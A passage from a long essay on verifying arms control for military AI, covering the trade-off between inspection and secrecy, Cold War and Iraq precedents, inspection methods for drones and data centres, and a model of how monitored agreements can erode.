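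If inspections revealed only whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible. Coe and Vaynman prove that this holds no matter how decisive the new weapons would be or how slowly A could respond, because a deal with good enough monitoring leaves A no weaker than it would be without one. In an online appendix, they extend the model to two states that can each arm and inspect, in which there is no deal if the trade-off is too severe for either state.

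The model assumes that each state knows what conflict would be worth to the other, and that A never mistakes compliance for cheating. Frequent false alarms would make deals harder, since A might punish B even when B had complied.

Some researchers doubt that inspections can replace trust. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, studied a database of 128 treaties and concluded that verification requires "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability". Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, think people misuse the word "trust". Governments often negotiate without trusting a rival to comply, as long as they think the rival also sees a benefit in a deal. The United States, for example, negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles with the Soviet Union in the 1980s, while Soviet violations of two earlier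 agreements remained unresolved. This example supports Egel and Vaynman, but inspections do require another kind of trust. The inspected state has to believe that the inspectors will not look for its other secrets, or could not find them.

### Iraq and the inspectors

Between 1990 and 2003, Iraq's government had much to hide about itself, even when it had little to hide about its weapons. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. American intelligence could not confirm the suspension from outside. Iraq had concealed the extent of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and kept most of its biological programme secret for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in a family quarrel.

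Only very intrusive inspections could have settled the matter, and they threatened Saddam's life. Inspectors needed to see his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also slept there. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman cite research showing that the CIA penetrated the UN inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sensitive sites of this kind.

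Senior American officials wrongly concluded that Iraq must be hiding weapons. Governments could make a similar mistake about military AI, because a state that refuses to show its targeting software may be breaking a promise or may only fear that an enemy will learn how to defeat it.

Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. The recordings are good evidence of why Iraq obstructed inspectors, but they do not show what Washington would have done with proof that the weapons were gone. It had been trying to remove Saddam for years and might have continued even with that proof.

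### Warships, armies and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships but failed to limit their armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers noticed. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns. The naval treaties therefore had no inspectors, but they still held down spending on large warships until the mid-1930s.

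Armies and air forces were harder to monitor from outside. Conscription gave a country a large reserve of trained men, and a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Inspections could have helped, as the Allies had found when they supervised Germany's disarmament after 1918. But Germany had lost a war and had little choice. Britain refused similar inspections, partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it could tolerate the shortage only if it stayed secret. Britain had reason to hide this from friends as well as enemies, because it had promised in the 1925 Locarno treaty to defend France against a German attack. Inspectors would have shown the French how poorly equipped Britain was to do so.

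Wan and colleagues found that nearly 40% of the treaties in their database provide for no oversight. The naval treaties also suggest some caution in interpreting this figure. Some treaties without oversight may be empty promises, but others may have needed no inspectors because the parties could see enough for themselves.

The Cold War offers a closer comparison because the same two countries first failed to reach an agreement and later succeeded. In 1964, the United States proposed freezing the numbers of missiles and bombers on both sides, with extensive inspections, but the Soviet Union refused. American officials also privately decided that such inspections were not in their own interest, partly because Soviet inspectors might learn about American warheads. By 1972, satellites had made inspections unnecessary, and the two governments signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreements,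 known as SALT I. Coe and Vaynman point out that the negotiators also switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, which satellites could see much more reliably.

Satellites were less useful for monitoring intermediate-range missiles, which were small and could be moved by truck at night. In the first round of talks on these missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Moscow thought this would invite spying. American officials later had second thoughts. They nicknamed it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory, but they were more worried about access to the factories that made stealth aircraft.

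The second round, from 1985 to 1987, produced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned the missiles altogether. The main technical difficulty was that one Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which looked much the same from outside. American engineers devised a sensor for the factory exit that could tell the two apart without opening the container or revealing other details of the permitted missile.

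Soviet leaders had also become less worried about the risk of inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspections of conventional forces would let foreigners see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The politicians outvoted him. They had come to think the generals cared more about avoiding embarrassment than protecting military secrets.

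This last episode supports the theory less clearly than it first appears. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race for economic and political reasons, and a leader who badly wants a treaty may persuade himself that inspections are safe. If so, a change of aims led to the new view of the trade-off, and intentions mattered after all. The comparison between 1964 and 1972 is clearer evidence because satellites improved regardless of what either government wanted. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. That share indicates how important the cases are, not how much arming the trade-off caused.

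### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped the warheads that each country deployed on long-range missiles and bombers, along with the launchers (RUSI, *New START Expiry*, 2026). Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, and the two exchanged about 2,000 notifications a year about their forces (European Leadership Network, *Life without the New START treaty*).

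The inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, well before the treaty ended. Vladimir Putin refused to readmit inspectors in 2023, after which some people called the treaty a "zombie", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. In a speech that February, Putin complained that the West was helping Ukraine to attack the bomber bases that American inspectors wanted to visit. This may have been a pretext, since he had other reasons to put pressure on Washington, but it is the objection that Coe and Vaynman's model would predict. A war makes information about air bases more valuable to an enemy, so inspections that were safe in 2019 might no longer have been safe in 2023.

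In September 2025, the Kremlin offered to keep to the treaty's main numerical limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently did not reply before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. On the day the treaty expired, he called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". No talks on one were under way then, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026). On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits on nuclear arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

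The United States and Russia had spent decades working out how to inspect each other's missiles without giving away too much. Their failure to replace New START suggests that a workable method of inspection is not enough if relations are bad and the leaders have other priorities. Military AI starts from a worse position because nobody has yet worked out how to inspect it this way.

### Distinguishability and integration

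Some technologies make the trade-off much worse than others. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain this with two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military use of a technology from a civilian or permitted one. Integration is how widely a state's armed forces and economy use the technology. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies their work to AI.

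Each property affects a different part of Coe and Vaynman's model. If a banned weapon looks like a permitted product, A's satellites help little, and inspectors need more access to have the same chance of detecting a violation. If B uses the technology widely, each inspection exposes more of its other secrets, so the value of conflict shifts in A's favour more quickly.

Arms control can often cope with one of these problems. The same plant can make nuclear fuel for a power station and material for a bomb, so international inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear plants are separate from most other military and industrial activity, so inspectors learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. Navies and merchant fleets use ships for many purposes, but a battleship is easy to recognise from outside.

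Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control. Satellites moved into it during the 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and both superpowers had come to depend on satellites for much of their military work. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union wanted to count the American space shuttle as one. The United States insisted that the shuttle was a civilian vehicle but struggled to find a way to prove it. A 1984 American report to Congress concluded that a comprehensive ban could not be verified, and that the disclosures required for inspections could create an unacceptable risk. Two further rounds of talks in the 1980s also failed.

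The table places three AI-related technologies alongside the older ones.

| Technology | Telling banned from permitted uses | Range of uses | Prospects for a verified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Fairly easy by satellite | Narrow | Good |
| Nuclear material | Requires access to the plant | Narrow | Fair, with inspectors |
| Large warships | Easy from a distance | Wide | Fair, with few or no inspectors |
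| Armed drones | Hard, especially if the rule concerns autonomy | Wide | Poor |
| Targeting software | Very hard | Very wide | Very poor |
| Large computing clusters | Easy to find, hard to tell what they are computing | Very wide | Uncertain |

A large drone carrying missiles under its wings is fairly easy to recognise as a weapon, but a small quadcopter carrying a grenade may have started out as a camera drone from a shop. A rule requiring human control makes even the large drone hard to classify, because the permitted and banned versions may differ only in their software. Both versions are military, so knowing that a drone belongs to an army does not show whether it is permitted.

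Targeting software is even harder to verify. A program that finds vehicles in satellite images might be counting lorries at a port or choosing targets for artillery. To find out which, an inspector would want to see the data it receives and the orders that follow. Those would also reveal which sensors an army has, what they miss and how quickly its commanders act. If the army uses the same system for intelligence, supply and planning, the inspector would learn much about how it fights.

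Large computing clusters, the data centres where companies train the most powerful AI models, have features of both groups. Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, points out that they are big industrial sites that need a lot of electricity and cooling, and chips from a concentrated supply chain. This makes them relatively easy to find. But the same cluster may serve scientists, commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. To check whether a training run broke an agreed limit, a monitor might ask how many chips the cluster has, how they are connected and what they are working on. The answers could also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis.

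A limit on clusters would also fail to cover many of the weapons that concern the negotiators in Geneva. A program that recognises trucks from a small drone can run on a cheap chip, and training it takes far less computing than training a frontier model. Monitoring clusters might show that a rival was developing a powerful general-purpose system, but it would not show whether an operator could stop a drone.

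States might instead regulate what armies do, not the technology they use. Such rules avoid some inspections, but states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. If a rule requires human control, outsiders learn little about compliance even from the damage, because a burnt-out truck looks the same whether a person or a program chose to hit it.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

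Satellites made SALT I possible, but Daley argues that AI could make arms control harder, even though it might spot violations that human analysts would miss. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any AI training run above a certain size. Laboratories and data-centre operators in both countries would give limited records of their chip use to a technical body that the two governments ran jointly.

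The records might look harmless by themselves, but they could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing base is when combined with satellite images, electricity use and hiring news. Each government would also have to consider what its rival might learn in five years by running better AI over the stored records. A cautious government would therefore hand over less. Its rival would then be less sure that it was complying and would ask for more, which would make the government even more cautious. Daley writes that "a technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement".

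Better analysis shrinks the room for agreement only if it reveals B's other secrets faster than it reveals cheating, or if B cannot tell how much it is giving away and assumes the worst. Suppose better analysis doubles what A learns from each visit about both B's compliance and B's defences. B could allow half as many visits, and both states would be where they started. In the earlier example, by contrast, doubling the leak for each increase in detection was enough to eliminate every possible deal.

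The worst-case version seems quite likely. Compliance is a narrow question, so a state can specify what evidence would answer it, but it cannot list everything a rival might infer from that evidence, particularly with methods that do not exist yet. But some improvements in AI will help a state interpret its own satellite images without its rival's cooperation, which makes inspections less necessary, as the first spy satellites did.

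Domestic politics can speed up the cycle. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington asked for seven. Some inspections were useful because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but no measurement could determine whether three or seven was the right number. Each government was deciding how much doubt it could accept. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which most needed inspection.

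Daley expects similar arguments over AI. Opponents of a deal can always describe a way to cheat that monitors might miss, and some of these methods will be real. Governments may respond by demanding stricter inspections, which makes the other side worry more about spying. He also accepts that his imagined agreement depends on both countries wanting it. A state that expected a lead in AI to give it lasting dominance would have little reason to tell its rival what it was training.

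### Filtering out secrets

Daley develops the best answer to his own argument, which he calls filterability. Inspections should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. In the earlier example, a good filter reduces how much conflict value moves to A as detection rises. If it removes the leak entirely, a deal is possible again.

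The sensor at the Soviet missile factory was a filter of this kind. It compared one part of the missile's shape with what the treaty allowed and left the rest hidden. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Soviets nevertheless later alleged that it recorded images several centimetres larger than agreed. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reduced the risk by limiting where inspectors could go. They had extensive access to reactors and centrifuge plants, but not to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this limit against critics who wanted inspectors everywhere, arguing that Iran might have refused a deal that gave its enemies a list of targets.

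A neutral organisation could also act as the filter, by inspecting everything and reporting only whether the state was complying. This would work if both states trusted it to report cheating and keep everything else secret. The UN teams in Iraq were supposed to be neutral, but the CIA infiltrated them, which shows why a government might doubt that its secrets would be safe.

These techniques are at an early stage for AI. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he thinks it is unproven that this could be done across a whole agreement against a hostile government. Although a mathematical proof can limit what one exchange of data reveals, it cannot stop a foreign intelligence service from combining the result with what its spies have found elsewhere.

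Software is also harder to verify than a missile's dimensions because it can change after an inspection. One measurement was enough for the missile sensor, since a missile's dimensions stay the same after it leaves the factory. A drone that required an operator's approval on Monday could have different software by Tuesday. Inspectors would have to repeat even a well-filtered check often, or find something in the drone that its owner could not quickly change.

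## What inspectors could check in an AI-enabled weapon

Inspection is easiest when a banned weapon differs physically from a permitted one in a way its owner cannot quickly change. The INF Treaty relied on such a difference, so it is a useful standard for judging what inspectors could learn from a drone.

### How inspectors told two missiles apart

American inspectors had to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 as missiles left the Soviet plant at Votkinsk. The two had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters on similar railcars, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. But the second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

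Up to 30 American inspectors could watch the plant's gates around the clock, but they could not go inside. When a railcar big and heavy enough to carry a banned missile came out, they could weigh it, measure it and pass it through an imaging machine that showed the length and diameter of the missile in its canister. Eight times a year, they could also choose a missile and look at it with the canister open, in case someone had hidden an SS-20 in an SS-25's canister.

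The United States had the same worry about missiles in the field, because the Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases to the SS-25. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so they emitted different neutron patterns. According to FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an American team took reference readings at one base of each kind in the summer of 1989. On later visits, a missile passed if its reading was within 50% of the reference. Otherwise the hosts had to open the canister. The inspectors could also have one randomly chosen canister opened, even if all the readings were normal.

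The system did not always run smoothly. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) describes a "rare low point" in March 1990, when a missile left Votkinsk during a dispute between the two sides. But the measurements worked without being very precise, because the Soviet Union could not turn an SS-25 into an SS-20 without rebuilding it.

The treaty text, printed in the Los Angeles Times (1987), allowed a party to make a missile stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a banned one. Software is designed to be interchangeable, so an inspector could weigh, X-ray and photograph a drone that waits for an operator's command and get the same results from one that does not.

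### The case that verification is impossible

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the 2021 final report by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". The commission opposed a global ban but urged the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to develop ways of showing other countries that a weapon works as intended without revealing sensitive details. It also thought some promises were worth making even if nobody could check them, such as a joint pledge that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

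In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024), a German physicist who has worked on disarmament since the 1980s, agrees with the commission that an inspector cannot confirm in advance that a drone is unable to attack by itself. But he thinks investigators could find out afterwards whether a person had controlled an attack. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful about inspecting the drone itself, and argues that inspectors would need to see only the parts of its software connected to its weapon. Many experts had assumed that inspectors would need to read all of the software, since a banned program could be hidden anywhere.

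Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use the two Soviet missiles to show what AI lacks. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can compare with an objective standard, but researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet give evidence that the whole field would accept. This is a serious problem for verifying how a large model would advise a general in a crisis. Checking whether a drone can fire without a command is a narrower task, however, and an inspector might manage it without understanding how the drone recognises a truck.

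Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further than the commission and call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary. They point out that one AI model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon, with nothing for an inspector to see in between. (They disclose that an AI model largely wrote this part of their essay.) The argument is strong against rules on how people use general-purpose models but weaker against rules on equipment. They themselves want the United States to deny advanced chips to China, which depends on being able to find out where the chips go.

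### Six possible rules

Breakout time is how long a state would need to move from compliance to a banned capability. Mittelsteadt quotes the American official Paul Nitze's standard that effective verification should reveal a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. Inspections every few months might be enough if a state would need a year to build a banned missile force, but even weekly inspections would probably come too late if it could update all its drones overnight.

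The table compares six rules that states might adopt. The breakout times are rough estimates for a state that has prepared in advance, because nobody has measured them.

| Rule | What an inspector could look for | How it could fail | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on armed uncrewed vehicles | Bomb bays, guns, mounting points for weapons | Soldiers attach explosives to civilian drones | Months for large aircraft, days for small drones |
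| Ban on autonomous attack | Nothing on the outside; inside, whether onboard software can give the order to fire | The owner changes the software after the inspection | Hours or days |
| Ban on attacking people | Types of sensor and warhead, and the list of permitted targets | The owner adds people to the list | Hours or days, but longer if the sensors cannot detect people |
| Duty of human approval | Records of each attack | Missing or staged records, or operators who approve without looking | None: a commander can simply stop asking |
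| Cap on numbers | Weapons in depots, output of factories | Hidden stocks, converted civilian drones | Months for large aircraft, weeks for small drones |
| Cap on computing used to train models | Chips, electricity use, records of what data centres run | Hidden or scattered chips, more efficient training | Months, but shrinking |

For a weapon like the Harpy, a ban on attacking people is easier to check than a ban on all autonomous attacks. An inspector who confirmed that the drone could detect only radar signals would know that it could not pick out a soldier, although it might still kill a radar's crew. A drone with a camera is much harder to inspect, because its software has to recognise people to avoid attacking them, and that ability is most of what the owner would need to target them.

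The ban on autonomous attack limits what a weapon is able to do, so an inspector has to examine the weapon to check compliance. That examination can't establish whether soldiers fulfil the duty of human approval, because a state could keep a drone that was able to attack alone and still have a human approve every attack it made. To check that duty, an investigator has to examine the attacks.

Broad rules are generally easier to verify but harder for armies to accept. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) suggests that states worried about swarms of small drones that target people could ban all small armed drones, including those without AI, so that inspectors would not have to determine which ones use it. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, even though the parties were mainly worried about those with nuclear warheads. Altmann agrees that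 a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest to verify, but he thinks it is too late because around 40 countries already had armed drones when he wrote and would not give them up any time soon.

### Inspecting the outside

States already know how to inspect the outside of a weapon. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe capped the numbers of tanks, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons. Each party told the others what it had and where, and supplied photographs of each type. For tanks and some other armoured vehicles, it also gave the calibre of the main gun and the unladen weight. Inspectors then visited the bases, counted the vehicles and compared them with the declarations.

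That treaty is defunct, but the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, uses some of the same methods. Altmann would extend them to uncrewed weapons. A state would declare each type, giving its size and a photograph, and would accept visits to its bases and observers at its exercises. The observers could look for bomb bays, guns and places to attach weapons under the wings.

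Inspection would work fairly well for large drones, which need runways, hangars and purpose-built weapon mounts, but badly for small quadcopters. Inspectors could count the quadcopters in a depot but not the ones in shops, which an army could buy and arm within days. A cap on numbers has the same weakness. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that states could agree not to build up huge drone fleets, which would be relatively easy to verify, but Aarne and Petrie do not know how to stop a country from converting its civilian drones.

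### Inspecting the part that fires

Mittelsteadt's method treats a drone as a collection of smaller systems, such as navigation, communications, fuel management and weapon release. States would agree in advance which of these to open to inspectors ("verification zones") and which to keep closed ("quarantine zones").

Suppose the rule is that a person must order every attack. The inspection would go roughly as follows:

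1. The owner opens the weapon-release system, including its code and wiring. The rest of the drone stays closed, and the inspector assumes that it contains AI.
2. The inspector checks that there is no AI in the weapon-release system.
3. The inspector traces every path by which an order to fire could reach it. If any path starts in a closed part of the drone, the drone fails.
4. If the only path starts with a human operator, and every step of it is open to inspection, the drone passes.

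Many drones would fail inspection because their systems are closely connected. Mittelsteadt proposes fitting them with a checkpoint, a short, simple program that every instruction to the weapon must pass through. It could accept target coordinates from the navigation software but block an order to fire unless it came from an approved human source. An inspector would then need to understand only a few pages of code, and the owner could keep most of its secrets. However, the checkpoint might slow the drone down and give hackers something to attack.

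The method also has to cover the control station at the other end of the radio link. A checkpoint on the drone could show that the order to fire came from the station, but a program there might have sent it. An inspector would therefore have to trace the order to a button that only a person can press.

Inspectors might instead look for AI chips, which would reveal less than reading code. If the weapon-release system has no such chip and no connection to the rest of the drone, AI probably does not control it. But Mittelsteadt concedes that ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly, and may be good enough for small drones. The check would therefore be least reliable for small drones, which are the most numerous weapons.

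None of these inspections stops the owner from changing the software afterwards, as Mittelsteadt and CNAS acknowledge. One way to detect such a change is with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a mathematical function calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. An inspector could record the hash of the approved software without learning any secrets, then compare it with the hash at the next visit.

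Matching hashes would show that the drone had the approved software on both days, but not what it had in between. An army could load different software for a week of fighting and put the old version back before the inspectors returned. Mittelsteadt suggests a device that would calculate the hash every so often and broadcast it to an observer, but an army at war is unlikely to want its drones sending extra signals.

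Mittelsteadt also suggests a sensor to pick up the faint electromagnetic radiation that a computer gives off. Inspectors would return if the pattern changed. Researchers funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used a similar technique to detect malicious software more than 99% of the time. Detection would be harder on a battlefield than in a laboratory, however. Mittelsteadt lists jamming equipment among the things that could distort the readings, and an army would most want its drones to act alone when jamming is heavy.

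Hashes are in everyday use, and the radiation technique has worked in experiments. Mittelsteadt proposed verification zones, checkpoints and permanent sensors for drones as ideas for engineers to develop.

### Sealed records of attacks

Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed a different approach in 2013. They would let armies keep their software secret and require evidence that a person had controlled each attack. The method has five steps:

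1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands sent and received, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The weapon separately records when it fired. Both records stay with the army in "black boxes".
2. Each device calculates a hash of its own record and stores it with the time in a "glass box" that outsiders can read.
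3. Immediately after the attack, the station sends its hash to the weapon, which stores it as evidence that the two were in contact.
4. An international organisation collects the hashes during inspections or over a secure connection. The hashes would be useless to an enemy.
5. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the organisation asks for the full records of some attacks. It chooses them at random or because something looks suspicious. If a record produces the hash that the organisation already holds, nobody has altered it since the attack.

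Armies already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks, and the extra software is cheap and widely available. But no one has built or tested the complete system, and Altmann says researchers still need to study how states might cheat.

The hash proves that a record is unaltered, but not that it was genuine when it was made. An army could film an operator pressing a button that was not connected to anything. It could also leave out an attack, so the organisation would have no hash to ask about. Altmann suggests looking for outside evidence, such as witness accounts, videos on the internet, reactions too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could have controlled. Such evidence might expose widespread cheating, but it would often fail to reveal a few autonomous attacks among thousands of approved ones.

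Drones that destroy themselves when they hit a target would also destroy their records. Altmann would have the drone send its information to the control station before the attack, and the station would calculate both hashes. That removes the independent check, since a dishonest army would control the only surviving device. Jamming could also make an honest army look guilty, because if the link failed after an operator approved an attack, the record would be incomplete, much as if the drone had acted alone.

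Investigators could learn little about the quality of the operator's judgment, even from perfect records. A video might show that a person approved forty targets in ten minutes. Whether this counts as human control depends on how states write the rule, and investigators could not determine this by checking a hash.

### Chips and data centres

A cap on the computing used to train AI models would apply to industrial sites, not to weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could verify rules for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. An inspector would have to establish that the declared work is what the owner says it is, and that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. The paper describes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on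 its own if fully developed.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their own activity for confidential analysis | Some features common, but not secure enough against a hostile state |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research; could be added to existing chips |
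| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar instruments help to estimate how much work the chips did | Needs research; could be added to existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Could start soon; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon; depends on how well people lie |
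| National intelligence | Spy agencies look for violations | Already exists, but outsiders cannot easily check its findings |

Inspectors would combine several of the technical layers to account for how a data centre's chips are used. The operator declares how many chips it has and what they have been used for. Inspectors count the chips, rerun a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, and use the power readings to judge whether the total is plausible. They then assess whether the remaining chip time would be enough for a banned training run.

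For example, a data centre running 10,000 chips for a 30-day month provides 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 7 million, 200,000 remain unaccounted for each month. A banned run that needed 5 million chip-hours would take more than two years using only those hours, but 25 such data centres working together could finish it in a month.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this kind of scattered training a major difficulty. Developers usually train large models in a few big data centres, but a state trying to hide a run would have good reason to spread it out. One answer is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but an outside connection that is fast enough to send text to users and too slow to exchange the data needed for training.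 Inspectors could count chips and install security cameras straight away if governments let them in, but most of the other methods needed years of research.

Hardware guarantees would attach a second processor to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could confirm what the chip had done or prevent it from doing certain things. Rival states would need to trust the factory, so Aarne and Petrie suggest having each side make one of two processors whose results must match. They also suggest that inspectors take apart a random sample of the finished devices. If inspectors tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices.

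A similar device in a drone might prove that the drone would not fire without a human command. This could solve the problem of overnight software updates, because the processor would block any program that broke the rule. Aarne and Petrie call the idea "quite speculative". Engineers would have to turn the legal rule into something a processor could check, which would be difficult because a chip can hardly distinguish dropping a parcel from dropping a bomb. They would also have to stop the owner from replacing the whole chip when a war began. If the owner could swap the chip in a workshop, the device would extend breakout time from hours to perhaps weeks. That would be an improvement, though a state could still prepare replacement chips in secret.

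### Why a good agreement may not last

The time available to catch a violation can shrink even while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause the development of frontier AI, with the follower six months behind the leader. If the follower cheats from the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it benefits less from the leader's existing advances as it gets closer. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating after one year needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. An inspector comparing the two countries' AI systems would see no change before the cheating began.

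The agreement survives as long as monitoring is good enough to deter cheating and cheap enough for both countries to want it. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, before paying for monitoring, and 1.0 if they race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If its rival finds out in time and restarts its own programme, the cheat gets 1.0. Cheating therefore does not pay if the chance of discovery is at least

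(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 0.32

As catch-up time falls, monitors have less time to find a violation, so each country has to spend more to keep the chance of finding it at 32%. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs each country 1.5, which is all it gains from cooperating, and the agreement is no longer worth keeping. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring were half as expensive, but could not start if monitoring were twice as expensive. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the limit would be 10.9 months.

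These dates depend on values Gan chose for illustration, so they do not predict how long a real treaty would last. The model also leaves out the military secrets a country might lose to inspectors, which would add to the burden of monitoring. A 32% chance of discovery is a low standard, because a country that cheated anyway would escape discovery about two times in three. A government that could not tolerate that risk would have to pay for more monitoring, and its agreement would end sooner.

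Gan's model concerns frontier AI, not weapons, but a cap on drones could weaken in a similar way. If two countries each kept 10,000 military drones while their civilian factories doubled in size, the balance between their armies would look the same, but either country could exceed the cap faster. A ban on autonomous attack has less warning time to begin with, because an army can already update its software overnight.

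### From past conduct to future use

If governments gave them enough access, inspectors could use existing methods to establish some facts about capability. They could count large drones, confirm that a weapon had no camera and find most big data centres. With more research, they might also be able to show that a particular drone could not fire without an outside command on the day they examined it. As for past conduct, sealed records could show that a person had approved the attacks whose records the investigators saw.

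Such evidence is most useful where breakout is slow, because a state that would need months to build the banned weapons can't do much harm the day after an inspection. If breakout takes one night, a clean inspection gives almost no assurance about the following week. The records are limited in a different way, because an army that always consulted its operators while it was winning might stop when it began to lose, and investigators would not receive the first incriminating record until months later.

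The INF Treaty had the same limit, even with better measurements. The right to watch the gates at Votkinsk lasted up to 13 years, ending by 2001. The treaty itself lapsed on 2 August 2019 after the United States withdrew, citing Russian non-compliance (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019). The dispute was over a new cruise missile. Inspectors in 1989 could tell which missiles were leaving one factory, but not what a Russian government would decide to build decades later. A government with autonomous drones would not need a new missile or factory to break the rule. It could comply for ten years, then order the software update on the first night of a war if it believed the emergency justified it.

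## Does an emergency justify breaking the limits on force?

A government that lets its drones attack without approval in the middle of a war will probably argue that it had no choice. The British politician Stanley Baldwin made a similar argument in 1932. He doubted that any treaty against bombing cities would survive a war because, he wrote, a man with his back to the wall will use whatever weapon he has, regardless of what he has promised. The American philosopher Michael Walzer replies in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that people do not always attack the innocent to save themselves, and that they often have a duty to accept the risk instead. Desperate governments may well break their promises, but that does not show they are entitled to break them.

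### Five defences for breaking a rule

Military necessity is the legal principle that permits only the lawful force needed to achieve a military aim. An army may blow up a bridge to delay an enemy, but it may not shoot its prisoners, even if guarding them slows its retreat. The Lieber Code, which Abraham Lincoln issued to the Union army in 1863, limited necessity to measures the law of war allowed. Some German jurists later argued that extreme necessity overrides the law, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg rejected this argument in 1948.

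The laws of war contain no general exception for emergencies because governments wrote them for emergencies and decided in advance which rules would allow exceptions. The Hague Regulations of 1907, for example, let an army destroy enemy property when the necessities of war "imperatively" demand it, but they make no such exception for killing a soldier who has surrendered. An army that cites an emergency to claim a further exception is relying on a circumstance the rules already take into account.

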